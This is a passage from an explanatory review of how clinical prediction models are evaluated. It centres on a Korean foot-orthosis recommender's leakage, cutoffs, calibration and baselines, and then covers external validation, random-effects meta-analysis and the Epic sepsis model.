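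Leakage can inflate AUROC substantially. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured this in 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.780 once they kept each person's recordings together. *Limits of Predicting Colorectal Cancer PDX Engraftment* (2026) analysed 1,007 attempts to establish tumour models from patients' cancers. AUROC was about 0.69 when attempts with the same tumour could fall in different folds and about 0.55 when they could not. Grouping by patient as well made little further difference, because most patients had given only one specimen.

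The Korean records also appear to include few repeat patients. Only 100 of the 6,355 patients had more than one visit, accounting for 207 of the 6,462 visits. But the researchers identified repeat visits by name, sex and age, so if the ages had to match exactly, a child who came back a year later for a bigger insole would have counted as a new patient. Patients under 18 made about 69% of the visits in the main analysis, and it would be odd for a clinic with so many growing children to see fewer than 2% of its patients more than once in six years.

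Information can also leak when researchers use the whole dataset to make a choice before they split it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an invented example with random labels, where no model can really do better than 50%. Picking the most promising inputs from the whole dataset first produces an accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 51.7% when they are picked separately inside each training fold. In Datta and Miranda Soberanis's study of blood samples from 59 people, the same mistake raised an AUROC from 0.711 to 0.998.

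Jung and colleagues kept their preprocessing and calibration inside the training folds. They say they did the same with tuning, but they also describe choosing each component's settings by the average AUROC across the cross-validation folds, which would mean the test visits helped to pick the settings. The effect on the average AUROC can't be large, because the model scored 0.809 before tuning and 0.816 after.

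All six years of visits were mixed together, so a model predicting a prescription from 2016 could have learned from prescriptions written in 2020. Testing whether the model still works when practice changes would need later visits or patients from other clinics.

### What the extra measurements added

The basic version of the model, Level 4, is named for its four recorded inputs. The fuller version, Level 8, adds the four measurements of the joints below the ankles. On the 3,717 visits that had the extra measurements, the average AUROC across the 15 components was 0.792 for Level 4 and 0.816 for Level 8.

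Comparing them on the same patients was the right choice, but the two rarest components account for almost two thirds of the gain. These are the reverse gait plate, with 12 prescriptions, and a deep, rigid insole known as a UCBL, with 26. The average gain for the other 13 components was 0.010. Each fold contains only two or three reverse gait plates, so a single patient moving up or down the ranking can noticeably change that component's AUROC.

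The comparison also leaves out the patients the basic version, Level 4, is meant for. The software is designed to use Level 4 only when the extra measurements are missing, as they were at 2,745 visits. The AUROC of 0.792 comes from the other 3,717 visits, where the software would use Level 8. The researchers found that these visits differed from the full set in age, sex, heel alignment and prescriptions, so Level 4 might do better or worse on the patients it is meant for.

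The table shows the Level 8 results for eight of the components. The last column is the positive predictive value when the software recommends every component with a probability of at least 50%.

| Component | Visits where clinicians prescribed it | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forefoot extension (carries the insole forward under the toes) | 3,248 (87.4%) | 0.879 | 90.3% |
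| Heel cushion | 2,406 (64.7%) | 0.783 | 76.7% |
| Multi-density foam base | 2,226 (59.9%) | 0.785 | 73.3% |
| Navicular support (holds up the inner arch) | 419 (11.3%) | 0.918 | 71.8% |
| Metatarsal dome (spreads pressure under the forefoot) | 392 (10.5%) | 0.858 | 38.0% |
| Lateral flange (a raised outer edge) | 100 (2.7%) | 0.845 | 100% |
| Kinetic wedge (helps the big toe joint bend) | 72 (1.9%) | 0.846 | 0% |
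| Reverse gait plate | 12 (0.3%) | 0.833 | 0% |

The positive predictive value can only be interpreted alongside the share of visits where clinicians prescribed the component. Recommendations for a forefoot extension were right 90.3% of the time, but recommending one to everybody would have been right 87.4% of the time. The model's best result was for navicular support, which clinicians prescribed at about one visit in nine. More than seven in ten of the software's recommendations for it were right. This makes sense because the support is for feet whose heels tilt, and heel angles are the model's main inputs.

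The 100% for the lateral flange probably rests on very few recommendations. Jung and colleagues report it with a standard deviation of 0.548 across the five folds, but if 100% were the average of the folds, every fold would be 100% and the standard deviation would be zero. The numbers fit if every lateral flange recommendation was right in three folds and the software made none in the other two, which were scored as zero.

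### An AUROC of 0.833 and nothing recommended correctly

For the reverse gait plate, an AUROC of 0.833 means that a patient who was prescribed the plate scores, on average, above 83% of the patients who were not. There were 3,705 patients without the plate, so a clinician working down the list from the top would have to look at about 620 of them before reaching a typical patient with the plate.

The positive predictive value for the plate was 0, most likely because the software never gave anyone a probability of at least 50% for it. Even a patient 100 times as likely as average to need the plate would have a probability of only 32%. The kinetic wedge also had a positive predictive value of 0, despite an AUROC of 0.846.

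Jung and colleagues conclude that AUROC can overstate how useful a model is for rare components, and they advise against relying on its predictions for them. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that AUROC correctly measures how well a model ranks people, so they see no reason to call it misleading, but that no AUROC is high enough to make a model useful by itself. The two positions are compatible, because the model's ranking for the reverse gait plate is probably better than chance but doesn't help a clinician decide whether to prescribe one.

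### Ranked lists

The software can avoid cutoffs by listing the components in order of probability. The 15 models run separately, so their raw scores aren't comparable, and a 0.6 from the heel cushion model may not mean the same as a 0.6 from the foam model. Platt scaling, described earlier, converts the scores to a common scale. Jung and colleagues fitted it inside each training fold with another round of grouped cross-validation, so the test visits weren't used to fit it. The scaling doesn't change how each model ranks patients, so the AUROC stays the same, but it can change the order of the components the clinician sees for a patient.

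The list depends on good calibration, but the article has no calibration plot, which Van Calster and colleagues consider essential. In their example, a model for ovarian tumours had an AUROC of 0.91 on new patients, but 23% more of those patients had cancer than the model's probabilities implied.

Jung and colleagues score the list in two ways. The hit rate is the share of visits where at least one prescribed component is among the software's top few recommendations. Coverage is the share of a visit's prescribed components that appear among them, averaged over all visits. Suppose a clinician prescribes a forefoot extension, a heel cushion, a metatarsal dome and a navicular support, and the software's top three are the forefoot extension, the heel cushion and multi-density foam. The visit counts as a hit, and its coverage is 50%.

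The software's top recommendation was a hit at 86.7% of visits. For the top three, the hit rate was 97.4% and coverage was 71.7%. Coverage rose to 97.0% for the top eight. Clinicians prescribed an average of 3.2 components, so even perfect software couldn't reach full coverage with a list of three. A list of eight contains more than half of the components the clinic can prescribe, and about five of them would typically be unnecessary.

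The software's top-three hit rate was 97.4%, but a hit requires only one correct component, so the rate doesn't measure how often the whole prescription was right. Clinicians also prescribed one component, the forefoot extension, for nearly everyone, which made hits easier to achieve.

### Comparison with the same insole for everyone

Jung and colleagues compared their model with other machine learning methods, and every method's average AUROC at Level 8 was within 0.01 of the final model's. They didn't compare it with a rule that ignores the patient. The calculations in this part, which are not theirs, use their counts to work out how such a rule would perform.

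The simplest rule, which always puts the forefoot extension first, would be a hit at 87.4% of the 3,717 visits, compared with 86.7% for the model. This comparison holds only if the model's figure comes from the same visits. The article does not state this outright, but the 95% interval for the model's hit rate, 85.6% to 87.8%, is consistent with it. The margin of 1.1 percentage points either side is what 3,717 visits would give, while all 6,462 visits would give about 0.8. Since 87.4% falls inside the interval, the fairest conclusion is that the model and the rule did equally well.

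The model does better than a fixed list when the lists are longer. A fixed list of the three most common components (forefoot extension, heel cushion and multi-density foam) would cover 66% of all the components clinicians prescribed, compared with 71.7% for the model. A fixed list of the eight most common would cover 90%, compared with 97.0%. These gaps are approximate because the fixed-list figures pool all the prescribed components, while the researchers averaged the model's coverage over visits. The published counts aren't enough to calculate the fixed list's top-three hit rate, but if clinicians had prescribed the three components independently of one another, it would be 98%, about the same as the model's.

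Another measure, Hamming loss, is the share of all yes-or-no answers that are wrong, with 15 answers per visit. The model's Hamming loss was 0.111, or about 1.7 wrong answers per visit. A rule that always gives each component's most common answer, yes for three components and no for the other 12, has a loss of 0.133, or about 2.0 wrong answers per visit. The model therefore makes about one fewer mistake every three visits than this rule.

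That improvement is real, but a reader who saw only the 0.111 would probably think it was much larger. Getting 89% of the answers right is not hard when most components are rare and "no" is nearly always correct. Van Calster and colleagues make the same general point about accuracy and recommend comparing any model with treating everyone and treating no one.

### Choosing a cutoff

A cutoff turns the probabilities into a short set of recommendations. For each component, Jung and colleagues tried cutoffs from 1% to 99%. Among those with a specificity of at least 95%, they kept the one with the highest sensitivity. For all 15 components combined, specificity was 96.00% and sensitivity was 28.71%.

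The researchers chose these cutoffs using the same out-of-fold predictions they then used to score them. Baygin and colleagues advise choosing cutoffs inside the training data, because otherwise the cutoff fits the quirks of the test cases. This probably makes little difference for heel cushions, which had thousands of cases with the device and thousands without. But for the reverse gait plate, the researchers chose the cutoff that best suited 12 particular patients.

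A bigger concern is that requiring 95% specificity allows more unnecessary recommendations the less often a component is prescribed. Clinicians prescribed the forefoot extension at all but 469 visits, so its cutoff can allow at most 23 unnecessary recommendations. To stay within that limit, the software must fail to recommend the extension for many patients who were prescribed it. For the reverse gait plate, which only 12 patients were prescribed, the limit is 185. Even if the software found all 12, only about 6% of its recommendations for the plate would be right.

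Van Calster and colleagues argue that a cutoff should come from medical reasons, and that demanding a minimum specificity has no basis in decision theory. Their alternative is to ask how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving out a needed component is *r* times as harmful as adding an unnecessary one, the software should recommend the component when its probability *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

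If omitting a needed device is as bad as recommending an unneeded one, the cutoff is 50%. If the omission is three times as bad, the cutoff is 25%. For the ovarian tumour model, a commonly recommended cutoff of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a cancer patient needs. Clinicians from different countries gave reasonable cutoffs ranging from 5% to 40%. They would probably also give a range for insoles, which could differ between a cheap heel cushion and a plate that changes how a child walks.

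### How often a recommendation is right

Positive predictive value falls when a component is rare, as the ten-patient example showed. With *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *f* for the share of visits where clinicians prescribe the component, it is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se \times f}{Se \times f + (1 - Sp)(1 - f)}$$

Suppose the software had a sensitivity of 29% and a specificity of 96% for every component, which are roughly the combined figures. In 1,000 visits, clinicians would prescribe the kinetic wedge at about 19. The software would recommend it correctly for five or six patients and unnecessarily for 39, so about 12% of its recommendations would be right. Clinicians would prescribe the forefoot extension at 874 visits. The software would recommend it correctly for about 253 patients and unnecessarily for five, so about 98% of its recommendations would be right, but it would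 miss the other 621 patients. The true sensitivity and specificity vary between components, but the large difference in the share of correct recommendations would remain.

At the same sensitivity and specificity, a test's positive results are less often correct when the condition is rarer, but AUROC doesn't reflect this. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a test with 68% sensitivity and 96% specificity. In a group where half the patients have the condition, 94.4% of positive results are correct, compared with 47.2% in a group where 5% have it. The AUROC is 0.934 in both groups.

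The share of a system's recommendations that are correct depends partly on how often clinicians prescribe the device, which can differ between places. Jackson, Sheerin and colleagues (2025), in *Custom Foot Orthoses*, analysed 1,000 orthosis prescriptions from about 70 podiatrists in New Zealand and found a heel cushion in 12% of them, compared with 64.7% of the Korean visits. If the software's sensitivity and specificity stayed at 29% and 96%, the share of its heel cushion recommendations that are correct would fall from about 93% in Korea to about half in New Zealand. Sensitivity and specificity might also change, which only a test in other clinics could show.

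In the New Zealand prescriptions, podiatrists added a heel cushion for 41% of patients with heel pain and for 8% of everyone else. Jung and colleagues left the diagnosis out of the model's inputs because they wanted the model to rely on objective measurements. None of its eight inputs records heel pain, so it may be missing one of the best clues about who needs a cushion.

### Is "safety-oriented" the right name?

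Jung and colleagues call their cutoffs "safety-oriented". They argue that the software should recommend a component only when its confidence is high, because unnecessary components can add cost, complexity or burden without clear benefit. They note that a clinician makes the final decision and that the ranked list offers a broader set of suggestions. They acknowledge that the cutoffs may omit components the patient needs.

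Those are reasonable arguments for a cautious mode, but its recommendations omit 71% of the prescribed components. Clinicians prescribed an average of 3.2 components per visit. The software recommends about 0.9 of these, misses the other 2.3, and adds about 0.5 that the clinician did not prescribe. Sensitivity was lower for patients under 18 (24.3%) than for adults (36.8%).

In the introduction to the same article, the researchers name omission as a safety concern, because an insole without a necessary component may correct the foot too little, and the patient's symptoms may persist or get worse. They also suggest that experienced clinicians could use the system as a checklist against omissions. The ranked list could serve that purpose if it were long enough, but the short set of recommendations could not.

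A useful comparison is the fixed list from earlier, under which every patient gets only a forefoot extension, a heel cushion and multi-density foam. The calculation again uses the published counts and assumes that the results for the cutoffs cover the same 3,717 visits. The breakdown by age supports this assumption.

| | Same three components for everyone | Software with "safety-oriented" cutoffs |
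|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 66% | 29% |
| Specificity | 93% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 71% | 66% |
| Wrong answers per visit, out of 15 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The fixed list is useless as advice because it never changes, yet its recommendations match what the clinician prescribed more often than the software's do. The software makes fewer unnecessary recommendations in total, about 1,750 against 3,270, but it misses about 4,430 more of the prescribed components. By this count, the software's cutoffs would be better than the fixed list only if an unnecessary component did at least about three times as much harm as a missing one.

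For an insole, leaving a component out seems unlikely to be safer as a general rule. A clinician can remove an unwanted heel cushion at the next fitting, although an unnecessary gait plate could be more of a problem. "High-specificity" would describe these cutoffs more accurately, without implying that omissions are safer for the patient.

### The preprint and the published article

Jung and colleagues reported a much lower sensitivity in their published article than in their preprint. In the abstract of the preprint, submitted in February 2026, sensitivity was 66.64% and specificity was 95.12%. In the September article, sensitivity was 28.71% and specificity was 96.00%.

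The abstract describes five-fold stratified cross-validation and "safety-oriented threshold calibration". The article describes folds grouped by patient, Platt scaling within the training folds, and a separate cutoff for each component. The abstract mentions none of these three, perhaps for brevity.

According to the preprint abstract, the software recommends two of every three prescribed components, but in the published paper it recommends fewer than one in three. Neither version of the paper explains the drop. Grouping the folds is unlikely to account for much of it, since only 207 visits were by patients who came more than once. The other results changed far less. The average AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.792 for the basic model and from 0.824 to 0.816 for the fuller one, and the top recommendation's hit rate rose from 86.5% to 86.7%. The models rank patients nearly as well as before, so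 most of the drop probably comes from the cutoffs.

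## Testing the system on patients from other clinics

Jung and colleagues trained and tested their foot orthosis model at one hospital, so its accuracy elsewhere is unknown without external validation. Articles use that term for tests on the same clinic's later patients as well as tests at other clinics, although the two can reveal different problems.

### Later patients, other places, and one clinic left out

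Temporal validation tests the model on later patients from the clinic that supplied the training data. It can show that patients, measurements or habits have changed since the training data were collected. It is a weak test of how far the model relies on that clinic's scanner, staff or stock, because most of these are still there.

Wongsak, Janyawongchot and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Deep Learning Model for Hip Arthroplasty Templating*, trained models on 688 hip X-rays from one Bangkok hospital to predict implant sizes, then tested them on 98 later patients. The article's workflow labels this second phase external validation, although the hospital used the same X-ray machine, surgical approach and makes of stem and cup throughout.

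The model predicted the cup to within one size in 48 of 54 hips, and a surgeon who laid transparent templates over the X-ray on screen did so in 45. For the stem, the model was within one size in 84 of 98 and the surgeon in 80. The surgeon did clearly better on the bipolar head, the large ball that surgeons fit when they replace only one side of the joint, with 41 of 44 within one size against 32 for the model. These counts are inferred from the reported percentages.

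The model's typical error rose from 2.20 mm in internal validation to 2.58 mm in the later patients for cups, and from 2.00 mm to 3.12 mm for heads, but fell for stems. Wongsak and colleagues suggest that rounding the predictions to real implant sizes explains some of the increase, but rounding to the nearest 2 mm would add less than 0.1 mm to the error.

The lens formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to 92 eyes was also tested under easy conditions, on patients of the same surgeon at the same hospital over the next 22 months. It overestimated their vault by about 200 µm, and the published averages give some idea why. Putting the first group's average measurements into the formula gives about 690 µm. This must be close to their actual average vault, because a formula fitted this way always reproduces its own group's average. For the later group, the formula predicted a rise to about 770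 µm, but the actual average fell to 579 µm.

About 50 µm of the predicted rise came from the angle of the tissue that supports the lens, which averaged 121.8° in the first group and 117.4° in the second. The averages don't show whether the eyes were different or the operators had started measuring slightly differently.

Geographical validation uses patients from other places, so it also tests the model against new scanners, staff, stock and habits. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) points out that a poor result may mean the model is flawed, or that the new clinic treats patients the model was never meant for. A model trained mostly on children's feet could do badly in a diabetic foot clinic and still work well for children.

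In leave-one-clinic-out validation, researchers train a model on records from all but one of several clinics, test it on the remaining clinic, and repeat this until they have tested on every clinic. This shows how much performance varies between clinics before anyone installs the software. But each round trains a new model, so the results apply to the training method rather than the finished product. If the clinics share a database or a measuring protocol, an outside clinic may also differ from them more than they differ from one another.

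*Comparable performance of machine learning algorithms in predicting readmission and complications* (Shaikh, Botros and colleagues, 2023) tested models that predict complications after joint replacement but do not recommend devices. It trained them on New York State's hospital database and kept back 6,000 patients from one joint replacement centre. The AUROCs there were similar to those in the rest of the state, but this is limited evidence that the models would work at other clinics, because the centre's patients came from the same years and the same compulsory reporting system. The paper also gives the centre's readmission rate as 2.94% within 30 days and 0.41% within 90, which is impossible because the 90-day rate includes the first 30 days. It also cites an earlier model, built on the records of US veterans, that had poor accuracy in a national database.

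Few developers test their systems on outside patients at all. Of the 150 joint-replacement publications Yapıcı could assess on this point, 27 tested a frozen model, meaning one that had not been retrained or adjusted, on outside patients. Twelve of the 27 concerned a single commercial planning program, so counting that program once leaves 16. Only seven publications clearly used patients from a later period, and for 86 he could not tell. Eight publications used "external validation" to mean some other kind of test.

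Evidence from other medical software suggests that performance usually drops. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review in which most deep learning models did worse on external data, almost a quarter of them by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *How Well Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Perform in Clinical Settings?*, Susanto, Lyell and colleagues reviewed 32 studies published between 2016 and 2021, of which only 12 gave results from real use. In one of them, treatment recommendations for childhood cataracts were 97.6% accurate in validation and 70.8% accurate in eye clinics. Those systems are now old, but the reasons for the drop still apply.

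### Why a recommender can fail somewhere new

Staff in different clinics measure patients differently. The Bangkok X-rays had no calibration marker, and someone cropped each image around the hip by hand before the software shrank it to 24 by 24 pixels. If a technician elsewhere cropped more loosely, every hip would look smaller, and the model would probably recommend smaller implants.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients on characteristics such as age, sex and pain. It fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing, when they also matched on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from the hospital's routines.

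Data that clinicians measure or ask patients for also vary with the clinician. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, about 20% of the variation in recorded hormone therapy was due to which clinician did the assessment. Heel angles are probably no more consistent. A model can even perform worse when a new clinic measures more carefully, because a model trained on rough angles gives precise ones too little weight.

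Implant sizes don't match across manufacturers, and the software also can't recommend a component that the training clinic never stocked.

Payment rules get into the data in a similar way. If an insurer pays for a rigid insole only when a surgeon has written a letter, clinicians will prescribe few of them, and a model trained on their records will reproduce the insurer's rule in countries where it doesn't apply. If the reference standard is the patient's outcome, the fitter's skill also matters. A clinic with a technician who makes excellent rocker soles will get good results from them, so a model trained there may recommend them to clinics where nobody has made one.

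Patient mix affects AUROC even when a model is sound, because patients who resemble one another are harder to rank. When researchers tested 104 cardiovascular models on new data, the median AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.76 in the original data. Adjusting for the new patients being more alike raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from patient mix rather than the models' quality.

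Local prescribing habits are probably the biggest difference between clinics for foot orthoses. Differences in patients' feet can't fully explain the gap in heel cushion use between Korea (64.7%) and New Zealand (12%).

More flexible models may lose more performance when clinics differ. *Bridging the Generalisation Gap* (2025) simulated eight clinics and varied how much the meaning of a measurement depended on the clinic. Random forests and gradient boosting (the method Jung and colleagues used) beat simpler models in internal validation, but their AUROC fell more at held-out clinics as the differences grew. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in real clinics.

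### Running the test

The researchers freeze the model version, preprocessing, Platt scaling and cutoffs before they see the new data.

Next they map the new clinic's measurements onto the model's inputs, which takes judgement. In *External Validation of a Machine Learning Model*, van der Gun, Selles and colleagues (2026) tested a Dutch model that predicts arm function six months after a stroke on 80 Danish patients. This is another analogue, since the model doesn't recommend a device. The Danish therapists had scored shoulder strength from 0 to 5, while the Dutch scale runs 0, 9, 14, 19, 25, 33, so the researchers had to match the levels by their descriptions. For heel angles, somebody would have to check whether inward or outward tilt counts as positive.

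Missing measurements can prevent external validation. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* could test only 24 of 131 published models for this dangerous complication of pregnancy, partly because its data lacked measurements the models needed and partly because the original articles described the models poorly.

The researchers then calculate AUROC for each component, separately in each clinic, because pooling the patients first can be badly misleading. For example, if one clinic prescribes heel cushions to 65% of its patients and another clinic of equal size prescribes them to 12%, a model whose only input is the patient's clinic would have an AUROC of 0.78 on the pooled patients but 0.5 within either clinic.

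*When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) describes this problem in walking data from people with Parkinson's disease. Differences between the clinics were confounded with the diagnosis, even though the clinics had used the same equipment, software and staff training. The article recommends testing a model that uses only the clinic as an input, to show how much the measurements add.

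#### Calibration

To check calibration in the new clinic, researchers fit this equation by logistic regression:

$$\text{logit}\big(P(\text{prescribed})\big) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the model's probability for a patient, and *α* and *β* describe how the clinic's actual prescriptions relate to it. Perfect calibration gives *α* = 0 and *β* = 1. A slope *β* below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. For example, if the fit gives *α* = −0.5 and *β* = 0.6, patients with a predicted probability of 80% receive the component about 58% of the time, and patients with a predicted probability of 10% receive it about 14% of the time. Researchers check whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall by refitting the equation with *β* held at 1 and looking at *α*.

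For predictions on a scale, researchers regress the observed result on the predicted one. van der Gun and colleagues got an intercept of 18.3 and a slope of 0.66 on a 57-point test of arm function. Patients predicted to score 10 scored about 25 on average, and those predicted to score 50 scored about 51. The median error was 5.7 points, against 3.9 in the Dutch patients, and the difference was not statistically significant. With 80 patients in one group and 58 in the other, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the model did equally well.

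The lens formula has the same fault. From the correlation and spreads that Wang and colleagues report, the slope of actual against predicted vault in the later eyes works out at about 0.43. (They print a line with a slope of 0.52, but a fitted line must pass through the point where both vaults are average, and theirs misses it by about 300 µm. It would nearly pass through that point if the axes were swapped.) With a slope of 0.43, a predicted vault of 400 µm is about right, but a predicted 1,000 µm corresponds to an actual vault of about 680 µm. Subtracting 200 µm from every prediction would correct the average but worsen the predictions that were already good.

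#### Net benefit

The last step asks whether the software's recommendations would be worth having. It uses the same *r* as the cutoff formula, the harm of an omission relative to that of an unnecessary component:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{correct recommendations}}{n} - \frac{1}{r}\times\frac{\text{unnecessary recommendations}}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of patients. Suppose clinicians prescribe a heel cushion for 12 of 100 patients and an omission is three times as bad, which puts the cutoff at 25%. The software recommends 20 cushions, eight of them correctly. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.12/3 = 0.04, as good as four correct recommendations per 100 patients and no unnecessary ones. Recommending a cushion to everybody gives 0.12 − 0.88/3 = −0.17, and recommending none gives 0. The software wins here, provided the clinic's own prescriptions were right.

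### Five clinics with a good average

With results from several clinics, researchers can use a random-effects model. It assumes that each clinic has its own true AUROC, scattered around an average. The average is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum w_i\,\theta_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

where *θᵢ* is the logit of the AUROC in clinic *i*, *sᵢ* is its standard error, and *τ* measures how much the true values differ between clinics. Working with logits keeps the final answer between 0 and 1. A prediction interval then gives the range in which a new clinic's true AUROC should fall:

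$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

Here *k* is the number of clinics and *t* comes from the t-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. The numbers below are invented, and each logit has a standard error of 0.15.

| Clinic | AUROC | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| B | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| C | 0.84 | 1.66 |
| D | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The standard errors are equal, so every clinic has the same weight and the average logit is 1.60, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83. The variance of the five logits is 0.266. Chance accounts for 0.15² = 0.023 of it, which leaves *τ*² = 0.243. The standard error of the average logit is √(0.266/5) = 0.23. The model looks decent on average, with a 95% confidence interval for the average AUROC of 0.72 to 0.90.

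For the prediction interval, *t* is 3.18 and the square root is √(0.243 + 0.053) = 0.54. The logit for a sixth clinic is therefore 1.60 ± 1.73, which is an AUROC from 0.47 to 0.97. The software could perform no better than chance there, or it could discriminate almost perfectly.

Some of that width comes from having only five clinics. Some statisticians use *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, which narrows the range to 0.52 to 0.96 but doesn't change the conclusion much. The interval also assumes that the sixth clinic is the same sort as the other five. Finding out what is odd about clinic E would be more useful than quoting the average.

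Prediction intervals from real studies can also be wide. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19, again an analogue for systems that recommend devices, which researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. Deaths averaged 65% of the number the model predicted, with a prediction interval for a new hospital of 23% to 189%.

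### Collecting enough cases of a rare component

A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. At the lower limit, that means 100 patients who received a component if clinicians seldom prescribe it, or 100 who didn't if they nearly always prescribe it. The table applies this lower limit to Jung and colleagues' counts.

| Component | Smaller group in 3,717 visits | Visits needed for 100 |
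|---|---|---|
| Heel cushion | 1,311 without | 280 |
| Forefoot extension | 469 without | 790 |
| Metatarsal dome | 392 with | 950 |
| Lateral flange | 100 with | 3,700 |
| Kinetic wedge | 72 with | 5,200 |
| UCBL insole | 26 with | 14,300 |
| Reverse gait plate | 12 with | 31,000 |

The Korean clinic recorded 6,462 visits in six years, so at that rate it would need nearly 29 years to record 100 reverse gait plates. The estimate of 31,000 visits is rough because it is based on only 12 of these plates, and the true number could plausibly be between about 18,000 and 60,000.

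Twenty-nine clinics of that size could collect the cases in a year, but each would contribute only three or four, far too few to tell whether the model works in some clinics and fails in others. Researchers can save effort by collecting every patient who received the plate and only a random sample of the rest. This is enough to estimate AUROC, and calibration can be recovered by weighting the sampled patients to represent everyone who did not receive the plate. If even this is impractical, the honest option is to remove the component from the software's recommendations and tell clinicians that it is missing.

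The rule of thumb is crude, and newer methods calculate the sample size from how precise the estimates need to be. Van der Gun and colleagues, who had 80 patients, calculated that they needed 47 to estimate their intercept and 48 to estimate their slope with acceptable margins of error, or up to 79 under less favourable assumptions.

Such calculations can be optimistic. Wongsak and colleagues wanted a margin of five percentage points and calculated that 51 cases would be enough for the cup, assuming that about 97% of predictions would fall within one size. The result was 88.9%, with an interval from 77% to 96%. The heart-device comparison by Kanschik and colleagues is similarly imprecise. It found a match rate of 86% in 66 patients, but the true rate could easily be eight points higher or lower, even before accounting for differences at a second hospital.

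### The Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals began to take local testing seriously because of a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did not recommend devices. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, much lower than the developer had reported. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. In later tests, AUROCs ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to a respectable 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. To explain the variation, researchers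 compared nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters, as described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

The timing of the predictions was another problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when researchers used only predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model gave higher risk scores to just 53% of the patients who developed sepsis. The model had been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A device recommender could have the same problem if, for example, one of its inputs were a pressure scan that staff order only for patients they already expect to give a custom insole.

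Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and each hospital can tune it on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
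| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUROCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the cutoff did not transfer between sites. A hospital with patients like Michigan's that used Emory's cutoff of 37, on a scale of 0 to 100, would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. Jung and colleagues' 15 cutoffs would also need to be checked in every new clinic.

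All four systems had tuned the model first, so this result doesn't show how it performs without tuning. Clinicians also saw the alerts during the study, and an alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the second problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and tested it on 198,494 later ones. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. The share of patients with sepsis was 1.2% under one definition and 2.9% under another. Changing the definition changed the AUROC almost as much as changing hospitals did in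 the four-system study.

### One external test, or a local test at every clinic?

The Epic case added to an ongoing debate among researchers about the role of external validation. In the older view, a developer tests the model on outside patients, and hospitals may use it if it passes.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue against relying on external validation in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*. They say that developers choose external datasets because they are available, and that testing on a few of them cannot show that software will work everywhere it is sold. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how, given how differently those hospitals treat people. They propose that every site test the model on its own past records, run it silently on current patients, tune it on the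 data collected, and repeat the testing for as long as the model is in use.

Van Calster and colleagues had argued earlier that year that no model is ever finally validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They still wanted more external validation, in many places, and a local test before use. They also objected to journals demanding "an external validation" with every new model, because this encourages researchers to pick one setting where the model performs well. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that people may mistake "validated" for approval for clinical use.

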